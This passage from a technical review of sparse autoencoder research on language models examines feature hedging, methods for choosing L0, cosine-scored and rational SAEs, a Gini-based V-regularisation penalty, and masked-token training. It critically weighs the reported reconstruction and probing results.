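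With an L0 of 11, the trained SAE learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, each of its latents blended several features, but its MSE on 100,000 samples was lower than the ground-truth SAE's (2.73 against 4.88). The ground-truth SAE's error comes from the features it has to leave out, which are about six of the 11 when only five latents are active. It leaves out the weakest, and each adds its squared strength of roughly 0.8 to the error, for a total of about 4.8.

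The perfect dictionary's MSE is 1.79 times that of the trained one, so anyone choosing between them by error at a fixed L0 would discard the perfect one. The same was true at the other L0 values below 11. At an L0 of 1, the trained latents bore almost no resemblance to the true features, yet their error was still lower.

At an L0 of 18, some latents also mixed features, but many stayed correct, whereas at an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. When the SAE's L0 is above the true L0, the ground-truth SAE has almost no error, so a wrong dictionary has no MSE advantage over it.

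The comparison isn't entirely equal, because the trained SAE could learn biases and the ground-truth SAE has none. A constant offset can make up for part of what an SAE fails to reconstruct. By a rough calculation, the best offset would reduce the ground-truth SAE's error from 4.88 to about 4.1, which closes about a third of the gap. Most of the rest of the gap must come from mixing.

### Feature hedging with two features and one latent

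A small example from the same paper shows why mixing reduces the error. The data has two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, at right angles and with strength 1. In 40% of inputs $f_1$ appears alone, in 40% both appear, and in 20% neither does. Because $f_2$ never appears without $f_1$, the two are positively correlated. The SAE has one latent, with a unit-length direction $d$, and no biases. The squared error is the squared length of the part of the input at right angles to $d$.

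The pure direction is $d = f_1$. The mixed direction is

$$d = \frac{0.6\,f_1 + 0.4\,f_2}{\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.4^2}} = \frac{0.6\,f_1 + 0.4\,f_2}{\sqrt{0.52}}$$

For the mixed direction, the error is $0.4^2/0.52$ when $f_1$ appears alone and $(0.6-0.4)^2/0.52$ when both appear:

| Input | Share of inputs | Error, pure direction | Error, mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ alone | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
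| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.400 | 0.154 |

The mixed direction has 62% less error and is close to the best possible mixture, which has an error of 0.153. But it is less useful, because steering with this latent to add $f_1$ also adds some of $f_2$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat this as a form of feature hedging, a term from earlier work on SAEs with too few latents to give every feature its own. Here the SAE has too few active latents.

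A second latent doesn't help recover the features if only one latent may be active at a time. One latent could point along $f_1$ and the other along $f_1 + f_2$, which would give every input zero error. But the latent for $f_1$ would stay off whenever $f_2$ was present, which is feature absorption.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general version for Top-k SAEs without biases. If an SAE's latents are all pure, tilting latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ lowers the squared error by about $2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j$ on inputs where latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present but left out of the reconstruction. On the other inputs that activate latent $i$, the error rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore always reduces the average error, so gradient descent that starts at the correct solution will move away from it.

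They tested this on five features with a true L0 of 2. They initialised the SAE with the true features and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, and the latents for those four all picked up a positive component of it. When they made the correlations negative, the latents picked up a negative component instead, and when they removed the correlations, the latents didn't mix features.

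The proof doesn't predict the last two results, although the paper presents it as covering negative correlations. Strengths are never negative, so the product $m_i m_j$ always favours a positive tilt. The difference is again probably due to the biases, which the trained SAEs had and the proof leaves out. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature. The latents then only have to correct for that feature being more or less likely than usual, and this correction has the same sign as the correlation.

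Negative mixing could be common in language models, because most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that also contains a negative component for Harry Potter. They suspect that such mixtures help explain why steering with SAEs often works poorly, but they did not test this.

### What the toy result implies for regularisers

The toy data show that, at equal L0, the SAE with the lower error does not always have the better features, but they do not show that higher error means better features. An SAE with 50 random directions would also reconstruct worse than the trained one at an L0 of 5, and its latents would be useless. An MSE ratio of 1.79 could therefore come from either a perfect dictionary or a useless one.

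Whether lower error conflicts with better features also depends on L0. At the true L0, an SAE with the correct features has almost no error, so a regulariser that noticeably raised the error would probably be moving the SAE away from them. Below the true L0, a higher error might mean that the regulariser had removed some hedging. These experiments don't show that any regulariser does this, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the correct dictionary by hand.

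If L0 is too low, part of the baseline's advantage in MSE may come from hedging, even when the regularised SAE has the same L0.

### Finding the right L0

On a real model the true L0 is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the average overlap between decoder columns:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their columns overlap. For example, two otherwise unrelated columns that each have a component of 0.3 along a third feature have a cosine of 0.09 instead of 0. The method is to train SAEs at a range of L0 values and look for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. On the toy data, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed roughly there when the 50 features were squeezed into 40 dimensions, so that the features themselves overlapped.

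Correcting L0 late in training works only if it started too high. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and gradually moved down to 11 still learned the right features, but one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

They also trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse-probing tasks peaked near the same point. They estimated the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma at 200 to 250, whereas most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100. Their estimate is also above the range of 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues found reasonable.

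This evidence is weaker than the toy result. Only the Llama curve has a clear minimum; the curve for layer 5 of Gemma is nearly flat over a wide range, so they relied on the bend just before the sharp rise. They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are far too low. The agreement with probing has another possible explanation, too. At a higher L0 each latent is active more often, which gives a probe on a few latents more to work with even if mixing stays the same. (That would not explain why performance falls again above 200.)

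There may be no single correct L0 for a language model. At an L0 of 750, the distribution of projections onto the decoder columns suggested that some Gemma latents were active too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on probing at high L0.

### Cosine-scored SAEs

Researchers can also compare error and usefulness on a real model by changing the encoder. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, did this without adding a regulariser. An ordinary encoder scores each latent by a dot product, which equals the length of the activation times the length of the encoder row times the cosine of the angle between them. A long activation therefore raises the scores of all latents that point even roughly its way. Most current language models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer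 reads it, so the model itself largely ignores this length. The new score is

$$s_i = e^{b_i}\,\lVert x\rVert^{a_i}\cos(x, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i}$$

where $w_i$ is the encoder row and $x$ is the activation after subtracting the decoder bias. With $a_i = 0$ the length has no effect, and with $a_i = 1$ the score is again a scaled dot product. Training sets $a_i$ separately for each latent, and the average came out at 0.08.

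They trained both kinds of SAE on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents, $k = 80$ and 500 million tokens. Explained variance was 0.770 for the standard SAE and 0.771 for the cosine one, an MSE ratio of 0.996. Accuracy with a one-latent probe rose from 0.667 for the standard SAE to 0.813 for the cosine one. A simpler variant with one exponent for all latents reached 0.808, with an explained variance of 0.769.

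The gain varied by task. In one representative run, accuracy rose from 0.644 to 0.992 for identifying languages and from 0.515 to 0.813 for programming languages, but barely changed for product categories and fell from 0.915 to 0.880 for sentiment. A language model could describe 19.2% of the cosine SAE's latents well enough to predict their activity, compared with 20.1% of the standard SAE's.

The main comparison is mostly sound, because the two SAEs share their data, width, sparsity and nearly all of the training recipe, and the averages come from three seeds with standard deviations of at most 0.013. The size of the gain is less certain. In three further experiments in the paper, nominally the same standard SAE, trained on 50 million tokens, had accuracies of 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731. The cosine SAE was more accurate in all three, by 7 to 12 points, but on Gemma-2-2B it led by only 3.4 points.

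The claim of matched reconstruction also needs qualifying. Explained variance was nearly equal on the three quarters of tokens with the shortest activations. On the longest quarter, Naihin and Stambler report that the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs. Errors that large on a quarter of the tokens would push the overall explained variance far below zero, so this figure and the overall 0.770 can't both come from the same tokens measured in the same way. Naihin and Stambler attribute the mismatch to the smaller variance within the quarter, but that doesn't explain why the reconstructions were so long. A few massive activations may be responsible, since the latents found only in the standard SAE were mostly active on tokens whose activations averaged 48 times the usual length.

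Naihin and Stambler attribute most of the gain to features that the standard SAE never learns. One of their own experiments points elsewhere. They took two SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, left the weights alone, and calculated the latents with the other SAE's score:

| Trained with | Read with | Explained variance | One-latent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Dot product | 0.709 | 0.694 |
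| Dot product | Cosine | 0.599 | 0.763 |
| Cosine | Cosine | 0.707 | 0.766 |
| Cosine | Dot product | 0.612 | 0.698 |

When the standard SAE's latents were calculated with the cosine score, it did almost as well at probing as an SAE trained with that score. So at this training length, nearly all of the gain comes from how the latents are calculated rather than from the directions the SAE learned. Sparsity may contribute, since the same kind of change in score raised L0 from 80 to 500 in a related test.

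The table also shows that a rise in error is a poor guide to usefulness. Swapping the score raised the standard SAE's MSE by 38% and its probing accuracy by 7 points. The same swap raised the cosine SAE's MSE by 32% but lowered its probing accuracy by 7 points.

### Rational SAEs

Reconstruction error can also fall a lot without changing probing results. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder's fixed activation function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials. All latents share this function, so it adds only 20 parameters. They copied the weights of published SAEs and trained for another 20.5 million tokens, keeping L0 almost the same.

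The error fell most for ReLU SAEs. On Pythia-160M, the MSE ratio was 0.25 for a ReLU SAE with an L0 of about 500 and 0.95 for a JumpReLU SAE. Because the new SAEs had extra training, Yin and colleagues ran a control that repeated the procedure with the activation function frozen. On another ReLU SAE, the ratio was 0.98 for the control and 0.65 for the full method, so the trainable activation function accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

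They then trained probes on all the latents of a rational SAE and of the ReLU SAE it started from, again on Pythia-160M. Average accuracy over eight tasks was 93.71% for the rational SAE and 93.69% for the original. The method had lowered the reconstruction error of every ReLU SAE they tried on this model, but it brought almost no gain in probe accuracy.

Shrinkage under the L1 penalty is a plausible reason. The learned function jumps upwards at zero, which offsets the shrinkage. This matters a great deal for reconstruction but much less for a probe, which can scale small values up through the weight it fits to each latent.

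The probes could use every latent, so the test can't show that the individual latents are as good as before. The score was also nearly 94%, which may have left little room to improve. A one-latent probe or an absorption test would be more informative. Yin and colleagues call the probing result a sanity check and say they did not otherwise study how the change affects interpretability.

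## A penalty that evens out responses to small text changes

"The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" mean opposite things, but an SAE's codes for the two sentences may differ by only a few per cent. Anyone using these codes to check medical records would want the difference to be easy to detect. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (Balogh, 2026) added a penalty, V-regularisation, meant to stop an SAE from responding too weakly to changes like this one.

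With the penalty, reported reconstruction error doubled in one comparison, hardly changed in another and rose five- to sevenfold in a third. The comparisons used different data and different training runs, so the penalty's effect on error can't be judged without knowing which comparison each figure came from.

### Relative response and the Gini coefficient

The idea comes from check digits, the extra digits that help a computer catch typing errors in an identification number. Some checksums miss certain swaps of digits because the swap leaves the checksum unchanged. Balogh looks for the equivalent in an SAE, which is a change to the text that leaves the code almost where it was. The measure is the relative response

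$$D = \frac{\lVert z' - z\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

where $z$ is the code for the original text and $z'$ the code for the altered text. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If the original code has length 10 and the alteration moves it by 0.5, $D$ is 0.05. Both codes come from the last token, so $D$ depends on how much of the change the language model has carried forward to the end of the sentence.

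$D$ treats the code as a whole, while *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examines whether each latent responds to the inputs it should. Absorption is one reason a latent may not respond. A code can have a large $D$ and still have this problem, because switching from a general latent to a specific one changes the code a lot.

Balogh groups pairs of texts into families, each with one kind of change, such as negations or swapped numbers. The penalty is the Gini coefficient of the responses within a family, a measure that economists use for inequality of income. For $K$ pairs with an average response of $\bar{D}$,

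$$V = \frac{1}{2K^2\bar{D}}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lvert D_i - D_j\rvert$$

Four responses of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.28 have an average of 0.1. The six differences between them add up to 0.80, and the double sum counts each one twice, so it equals 1.60. Dividing by $2 \times 16 \times 0.1 = 3.2$ gives $V = 0.5$. If all four responses were equal, $V$ would be 0. If only one pair produced any response, $V$ would be 0.75, the maximum for four values.

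In this example, the derivatives of $V$ with respect to the four responses are −3.1, −1.9, −0.6 and +0.6, so $V$ falls if any of the three smaller responses grows or the largest shrinks. It falls fastest when the weakest response grows.

$V$ depends only on the relative sizes of the responses. If all four were a hundred times smaller, $V$ would still be 0.5, and four equal responses of 0.001 would give a perfect score of 0. An SAE could therefore satisfy the penalty by responding weakly to everything. To check for this, Balogh also reports the average of the weakest fifth of the responses, both as $D$ and as the absolute movement $\lVert z' - z\rVert$.

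The penalty also assumes that every pair in a family should produce the same response. This is doubtful for word substitutions, since changing "cat" to "dog" alters the meaning more than changing "shop" to "store".

### Training on three language models

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\lVert z\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\bar{V}$$

where $\bar{V}$ is the average of $V$ over the families in a training step. The baseline is an ordinary ReLU SAE with the same L1 penalty and $\lambda_2 = 0$. The language model stays fixed throughout, so its activations for the text pairs need computing only once.

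Balogh trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The text pairs fall into sixteen families. Six families have 50 pairs each and cover substitutions, typos, negations, synonyms, number swaps and changes of word order. The other ten are medical and have 30 pairs each, with changes such as left to right, mild to severe, or milligrams to grams. The standard recipe sets $\lambda_2$ to 0.1 and draws eight pairs from each of three families at every step. A longer recipe sets $\lambda_2$ to 0.2 and uses all sixteen families at every step.

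These SAEs differ from most others in ways that limit how far the results apply to other SAEs. Each has only 4,096 latents, and the standard recipe trains on 320,000 activations (5,000 steps of 64), while Naihin and Stambler trained on 500 million tokens. The codes also aren't very sparse. About 35% of the latents in the GPT-2 baseline are active at a time, or roughly 1,440 latents for a vector of 768 numbers. The Qwen baseline uses about 700 and the Gemma baseline about 300. All three are far above the 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues found reasonable.

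### Stronger responses, including to typos

The penalty did what it was designed to do. These are the changes from the baseline, averaged over three seeds and measured on all sixteen families:

| Model | Imbalance $V$ | Weakest fifth of $D$ | Weakest fifth of absolute movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.292 | +0.056 | +5.4 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.232 | +0.130 | +10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.243 | +0.132 | +2.5 |

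The weakest responses rose, so the SAEs did not just become insensitive to everything. Balogh also trained JumpReLU SAEs and SAEs with a description-length penalty, which favours codes that take few bits to write down. Neither had the same effect, with both staying within 0.001 of the baseline on $V$ and on the weakest fifth of $D$.

A stronger response to a text change isn't always better. In a single run on Gemma, the average $D$ rose with the penalty from 0.342 to 0.614 for negations and from 0.212 to 0.676 for typos. This reversed their order, so that transposing two letters moved the code more than negating a sentence did.

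Other work suggests that SAEs already respond too strongly to typos. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small language model on stories without typos. When they put a typo in every word, the model's SAE activated nearly 30% more latents. They regard the extra latents as spurious concepts. V-regularisation cannot distinguish typos from edits that change the meaning.

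On GPT-2, the extra movement in the code barely changes the reconstruction. The weakest fifth of the responses measured after decoding rose by 0.0004, compared with 0.068 on Gemma and 0.041 on Qwen. Because the GPT-2 SAE has 4,096 latents and only 768 output coordinates, its code can change in many ways that leave the decoded vector almost unchanged, and the extra movement appears to be of this kind.

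The stronger responses extend to other text. Balogh tested the same SAEs on 72 further families, including 18 whose kinds of change were unlike any used in training, such as a different route for giving a drug. On those 18, the weakest fifth of $D$ rose by an average of 0.026 on GPT-2, 0.033 on Gemma and 0.040 on Qwen. On sentences from OpenI, a collection of chest X-ray reports, it rose by only 0.0023 on GPT-2 and 0.0037 on Qwen.

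The Qwen gain on X-ray reports also depends on how it is measured. For the negation and left–right pairs to which the baseline responded least, $D$ rose but the absolute movement fell, by a statistically significant amount for both kinds of pair. This can happen when the whole code shrinks. If a code of length 100 moves by 3, $D$ is 0.03; if its length drops to 70 and the movement to 2.8, $D$ is 0.04. Balogh therefore claims only a relative improvement on these reports.

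### The error ratio on general text

The doubling comes from a comparison of five training methods, with one run of each per model. Dividing each MSE by the baseline's gives these ratios:

| Model | V-regularised | Gain-normalised | JumpReLU | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.91 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 2.00 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

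On GPT-2, reconstruction error rose from 0.0034 to 0.0069, an increase Balogh considers modest given a tenfold fall in imbalance. Average imbalance over the six original families did fall from 0.302 to 0.026. On Qwen, the error rose from 0.0052 to 0.0104, and imbalance fell from 0.218 to 0.001.

The penalty may have improved reconstruction on Gemma, as Balogh suggests it sometimes can, but the regularised SAE also had more active latents (9.4%, against 7.2% for the baseline), which could explain at least part of the improvement. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiments, doubling the number of active latents cut the error to 0.76 of its former value. At that rate, 31% more active latents would give a ratio of about 0.90 even if the penalty had no effect. This is only a rough guide, because their SAEs were of a different type. The penalty also reduced imbalance less on Gemma than on the other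 models, only from 0.243 to 0.074.

The gain-normalised variant applies the same Gini penalty to a different quantity. It divides each $D$ by the relative change in the language model's activation, so a pair that barely changes the activation is allowed to barely change the code. Balogh says this variant does little harm to reconstruction because it puts less pressure on the encoder. But it doesn't make the original responses even. Average imbalance in $D$ rose slightly to 0.31 on GPT-2, rose to 0.31 on Gemma, and fell only to 0.19 on Qwen. There are no probe results for this variant, so its good ratios don't show whether it is worth using.

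These ratios vary widely across methods, which is a reason to distrust all of them. The JumpReLU SAE has 0.38 times the baseline's error on Qwen and 1.71 times on Gemma, where it also uses more latents than the baseline. In a second set of single runs, with the same penalty weight but all six families at every step, the V-regularised SAEs had an MSE of 0.005 on both GPT-2 and Gemma. In the first set, their MSEs were 0.0069 and 0.0119, respectively. Balogh doesn't name the data behind either set of errors.

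The other measurements do name their data:

| Comparison | Text | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five methods | Not named | One per method | Ratios of 2.03, 0.92 and 2.00 |
| Main comparison | OpenWebText | Three seeds | Normalised error changes by 0.0000 on GPT-2, −0.0004 on Gemma, +0.0006 on Qwen |
| Penalty on negation only | Held-out OpenWebText | One matched pair per model | Explained variance stays at 0.9997 on GPT-2 and goes from 0.9950 to 0.9958 on Qwen |
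| Pairs from X-ray reports | OpenI | Qwen only | Normalised error goes from 0.006–0.008 to 0.040–0.044 |

OpenWebText is a public collection of web pages. For the main comparison, Balogh gives only differences in normalised error, which can't be turned into ratios without the baselines' errors. The negation experiment gives some idea of those errors, since it left about 0.0003 of the variance unexplained on GPT-2 and 0.005 on Qwen.

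If the main comparison had similar baselines and normalised the error in the same way, a change that rounds to 0.0000 on GPT-2 means a ratio of at most about 1.2, and the ratio on Qwen would be about 1.1. A doubling would have required a change of about 0.005, more than four times the standard deviation of 0.0011 across seeds.

So the main comparison contradicts the doubling of reconstruction error on both models, and chance alone is unlikely to explain that. Different evaluation data or a different training recipe probably contributed. For general text, the three-seed result deserves more weight because its data is identified and its training was repeated. The negation experiment agrees with it. Both SAEs in that experiment started from identical weights and trained on the same batches in the same order, and the ratio on Qwen was 0.84.

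### The error ratio on the penalised kinds of change

The ratio is between 5 and 7 on Qwen's X-ray pairs. These sentences were new to the SAE, but the penalty had targeted the same kinds of change (negation, left and right, severity and anatomical direction). Balogh also found higher error on the pairs from new families, again mostly on Qwen.

SAEs often reconstruct unfamiliar text badly, although that isn't the explanation here. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) found that one SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 72% of the variance on the educational web pages it was trained for, 57% on chemistry and 46% on Russian.

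Medical text causes the same difficulty. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, found that SAEs trained only on medical questions explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance on such text than SAEs trained on broad data. But Balogh's baseline had an error of 0.006 to 0.008 on the X-ray reports, not much above the roughly 0.005 on web pages. The error on the reports jumped to 0.04 only with the penalty.

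The loss function is a likely cause. The reconstruction term covers ordinary text, while the text pairs seem to enter only through $\bar{V}$. The encoder can therefore lower the loss by moving the codes of these pairs, even if the decoder can no longer reconstruct their activations. Adding the pairs to the reconstruction batches would be an obvious remedy, but Balogh doesn't report trying it.

Koriagin and colleagues did train on reconstruction in a narrow domain, United Nations debates, and saw the opposite pattern. Fine-tuning their SAE on the debates raised explained variance there from 69% to 85% but lowered it on general text from 72% to 52%. In both studies, error rose on the text that the reconstruction term left out.

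An error of 4% is small by the usual standards for SAEs, but the difference between two sentences in a pair is small too. On Qwen, the weakest negation pairs in the X-ray reports have a baseline $D$ of about 0.03. If the activations differ by a similar proportion, the squared length of their difference is only about 0.1% of the squared length of the activation. An error of 4% could easily hide that difference, unless the error is nearly the same for both sentences and cancels out. Balogh doesn't report whether it cancels out, or how much the extra error disturbs the language model.

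General text is unsuitable for measuring the drawbacks of a penalty like this one. The ratio there was close to 1, but the people who would want V-regularisation care about doses and negations.

### Probes and separation tests

Most of the downstream tests train a linear probe and report its AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These probes read the full code, so they don't test whether any single latent stands for a concept, and Balogh doesn't claim that one does.

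The best result is for negation on Qwen, tested on sentence templates left out of the probe's training data. A probe on the language model's activations scored 1.00, compared with 0.85 for a probe on the baseline code and 0.91 for one on the regularised code. Regularisation therefore recovered 40% of the gap between the baseline code and the activations. No uncertainty interval was published for this result. For someone who only wants to detect negation, using the activations directly would still work better.

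Balogh also measured how confidently the probes separate the two sentences in the hardest pairs. This margin rose on all three models, with the largest gain on GPT-2, from 0.005 to 0.363. But the intervals for all three gains include zero, so even the GPT-2 gain could be due to the particular pairs in the test.

A closer analysis of 78 negation pairs on Qwen tested whether the penalty helps where the baseline responds least. The 16 pairs with the smallest baseline $D$ had an average margin of 0.302, compared with 0.590 for the other 62. The difference is statistically clear and supports the idea that weak responses are associated with less certain readings.

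The improvement didn't follow the same pattern, however. Most of the corrected errors were on pairs that the baseline already responded to. Errors fell from one to none among the 16 weak pairs and from seven to two among the other 62. The margin on the weak pairs changed by +0.055 (95% interval −0.087 to +0.257). Over all 78 pairs, the regularised code corrected eight errors and made two new ones (exact test, p ≈ 0.11).

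The separation test doesn't use a probe. It asks whether a change in meaning moves the code further than a harmless rewording does, and it reports this as an AUROC too. That makes it a good check on the worry about typos and synonyms. The table gives the difference from the baseline with two 95% intervals. The first treats the sixteen families as fixed, and the second allows for the fact that other families might have behaved differently:

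| Model | Difference | Interval, same families | Interval, other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | +0.037 | +0.013 to +0.063 | −0.014 to +0.087 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +0.048 | +0.024 to +0.077 | +0.007 to +0.091 |
| GPT-2 | −0.010 | −0.049 to +0.024 | −0.078 to +0.064 |

Only the Qwen result holds up under both intervals, which makes it the best-supported downstream gain in the paper. However, the test still measures how far the code moves, which is close to what the penalty trains.

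On X-ray reports the probes showed no reliable gain. For negation, the 95% interval for the change in AUROC ran from −0.002 to +0.008. For left and right, the margin on the hardest pairs hardly changed on GPT-2 and Qwen. On Gemma it fell by 0.075, with an interval from −0.163 to −0.012. A further attempt, aimed specifically at repairing the left–right direction, moved the code as intended but didn't improve the probe.

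### Whether gains need headroom

Balogh's explanation for the mixed results is that the penalty helps only where the baseline has headroom, which here means that a probe on the baseline code scores below one on the activations. The AUROC results with a known baseline look like this:

| Probe | Model | Baseline code | Change with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, new templates | Qwen 2.5 | 0.85 | +0.06 |
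| Severity | GPT-2 | about 0.92 | −0.156 |
| Severity | Qwen 2.5 | about 0.97 | −0.017 |
| Severity | Gemma 2 | about 1.00 | −0.061 |
| Dose | GPT-2 | 1.00 | −0.099 |
| Dose | Gemma 2 | 1.00 | −0.039 |
| Dose | Qwen 2.5 | 1.00 | −0.156 |
| Negation, penalty on negation only | Qwen 2.5 | 1.00 | −0.19 |

The only gain is in the row with the lowest baseline, as the explanation predicts. But part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a score of 1.00 can't rise. The lack of room to improve explains why the other rows show no gain, but not why scores fell, in some cases by more than the one gain.

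Balogh points out that the dose digit is plainly visible in the text, so any representation can supply it. That explains the baseline's perfect score, but it makes the drop to 0.84 on Qwen more surprising. The penalty itself may be a cause. If a change from 2 to 7 pills and a change from 90 to 40 points must move the code equally far, the distance no longer shows how much the number changed. The higher reconstruction error on such pairs could also be a cause, and Qwen has both the largest loss on doses and the largest rise in error.

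The severity results don't track the room for improvement either. In all three models, the baseline code scored at or near the level of the activations, so none had much to gain, yet the score fell nine times as much on GPT-2 as on Qwen.

The two negation rows are harder to reconcile with the explanation. Both concern held-out negation on Qwen, but the baseline scored 0.85 in one experiment and 1.00 in the other. Headroom evidently depends on the particular SAE and test as well as on the model and task. A baseline that scores poorly by chance will seem to have headroom, and another SAE will tend to beat it whether or not the penalty helps. Just retraining the baseline might have raised the score as much as adding the penalty did.

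Balogh tested the explanation more directly on synthetic data, where the strength of the task's signal could be adjusted. Using a rule fixed in advance, Balogh chose a setting in which the baseline's probe scored below 0.95 and a probe on the inputs scored above 0.99. There, the penalty improved AUROC by 0.016, and the reconstruction error stayed within 9% of the baseline's. As the signal grew stronger and the baseline approached a perfect score, the gain shrank to zero. This matches the prediction, but the standard error of the 0.016 gain was about as large as the gain itself, so the gain was barely distinguishable from zero even before it shrank.

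It is thus reasonable to expect a gain only where the baseline SAE leaves room for improvement, and there is little evidence that V-regularisation produces one even then. A fair test would use tasks on which several baseline SAEs all perform worse than the activations, then train several regularised SAEs on each.

Without such a test, a penalty could appear to work even though it weakened the distinction it was supposed to protect. In the experiment on Qwen with the penalty on negation alone, both quantities in the training objective that Balogh reports improved. The imbalance for negations fell from 0.113 to 0.0008, and the error on web text fell by 16%. However, the score of the probe for negation dropped from 1.00 to 0.81.

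## Masking tokens during training

V-regularisation adds a term to the loss. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the loss unchanged and alters the training text. Before the language model processes a passage, the method replaces random tokens with "...", each with a probability of 0.3 in the main experiments. The SAE then trains on the model's activations for the altered passage.

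For example, "The shop sells short stories by Scottish writers" might become "The ... sells short stories ... Scottish writers". The language model reads from left to right, so its activation at "short" now reflects a passage with a gap in it. The SAE takes in this altered activation, $x'$, and learns to rebuild it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x' - \hat{x}'\rVert_2^2$$

with the usual limit on active latents. It never has to work out what the missing word was. A masked autoencoder, by contrast, has to predict the hidden parts of its input. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, proved for a linear model that this can recover a feature that plain reconstruction misses. Their proof doesn't support the SAE method, in which the input and the target come from the same damaged text.

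Masking tokens at a rate of 0.3 changes nearly every activation. The activation at the tenth token depends on all ten tokens, and the chance that none of them is masked is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, so after the first few words of a passage the SAE rarely trains on an activation computed from unmasked text.

### Masking without a penalty term

Because the loss has no new term, the earlier proof that a larger penalty weight cannot lower the error doesn't apply directly. It does apply approximately when the masking rate $m$ is very low. Let $L_0$ be the loss on an undamaged passage of $n$ tokens, and $L_i$ the loss when only token $i$ is masked. Then

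$$L_m \approx L_0 + m\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i - L_0)$$

The sum acts as the regulariser and $m$ as the penalty weight, so the added error on ordinary text should at first grow with $m^2$. This approximation requires $mn$ to be well below 1, meaning that most passages have no masked token, so it is useless at a masking rate of 0.3.

If an SAE has the lowest possible error on ordinary text, no SAE of the same design can beat it there, whatever text the other one trained on. This guarantee doesn't fully apply to this experiment, because Narayanaswamy and colleagues used Matryoshka SAEs, whose training minimises the total error of the nested dictionaries rather than that of the full dictionary alone. A masked SAE could therefore reconstruct ordinary text better than a perfectly trained baseline.

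### Absorption and words that start with S

The main purpose of masking is to reduce absorption. The example of "starts with S" and "short" goes back to Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, who also proved that an L1 penalty encourages it. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", at right angles and of unit length. Most words beginning with S have the activation $f_1$, and "short" has $f_1 + f_2$. Now take an SAE with two latents and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of absorption:

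| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder column | Value on other S words | Value on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ | 1 | $1-\delta$ |
| "Short" | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ | 0 | 1 |

The reconstruction of "short" is $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1$, which equals $f_1 + f_2$ for every $\delta$. Absorption therefore adds no error, but full absorption reduces the sum of the latents on "short" from 2 to 1. If 20% of inputs are other S words and 5% are "short", the average L1 penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$) falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. In a Top-k SAE, full absorption instead frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

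At a fixed L0, keeping the general latent on for "short" uses an activation that could have reduced the error elsewhere, so a regulariser that prevents absorption should raise reconstruction error modestly.

The argument for masking is that it makes features occur together less reliably, which should help keep a general latent on when a more specific feature is present. In one toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues let the specific feature appear without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent stayed on at 0.67 when both features were present, instead of switching off. Narayanaswamy and colleagues expect masking to separate features in a similar way. For instance, the activation at the word "patient" in a hospital report probably contains a general medical feature that comes partly from the surrounding words. If enough of those words are masked, "patient" will sometimes appear with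 little of that feature.

This explanation doesn't work for first letters. "Short" begins with S regardless of the words around it, and masking the word removes both features. Yet the absorption test that Narayanaswamy and colleagues used scores first letters on single tokens from the model's vocabulary. If masking improves that score, their explanation is incomplete.

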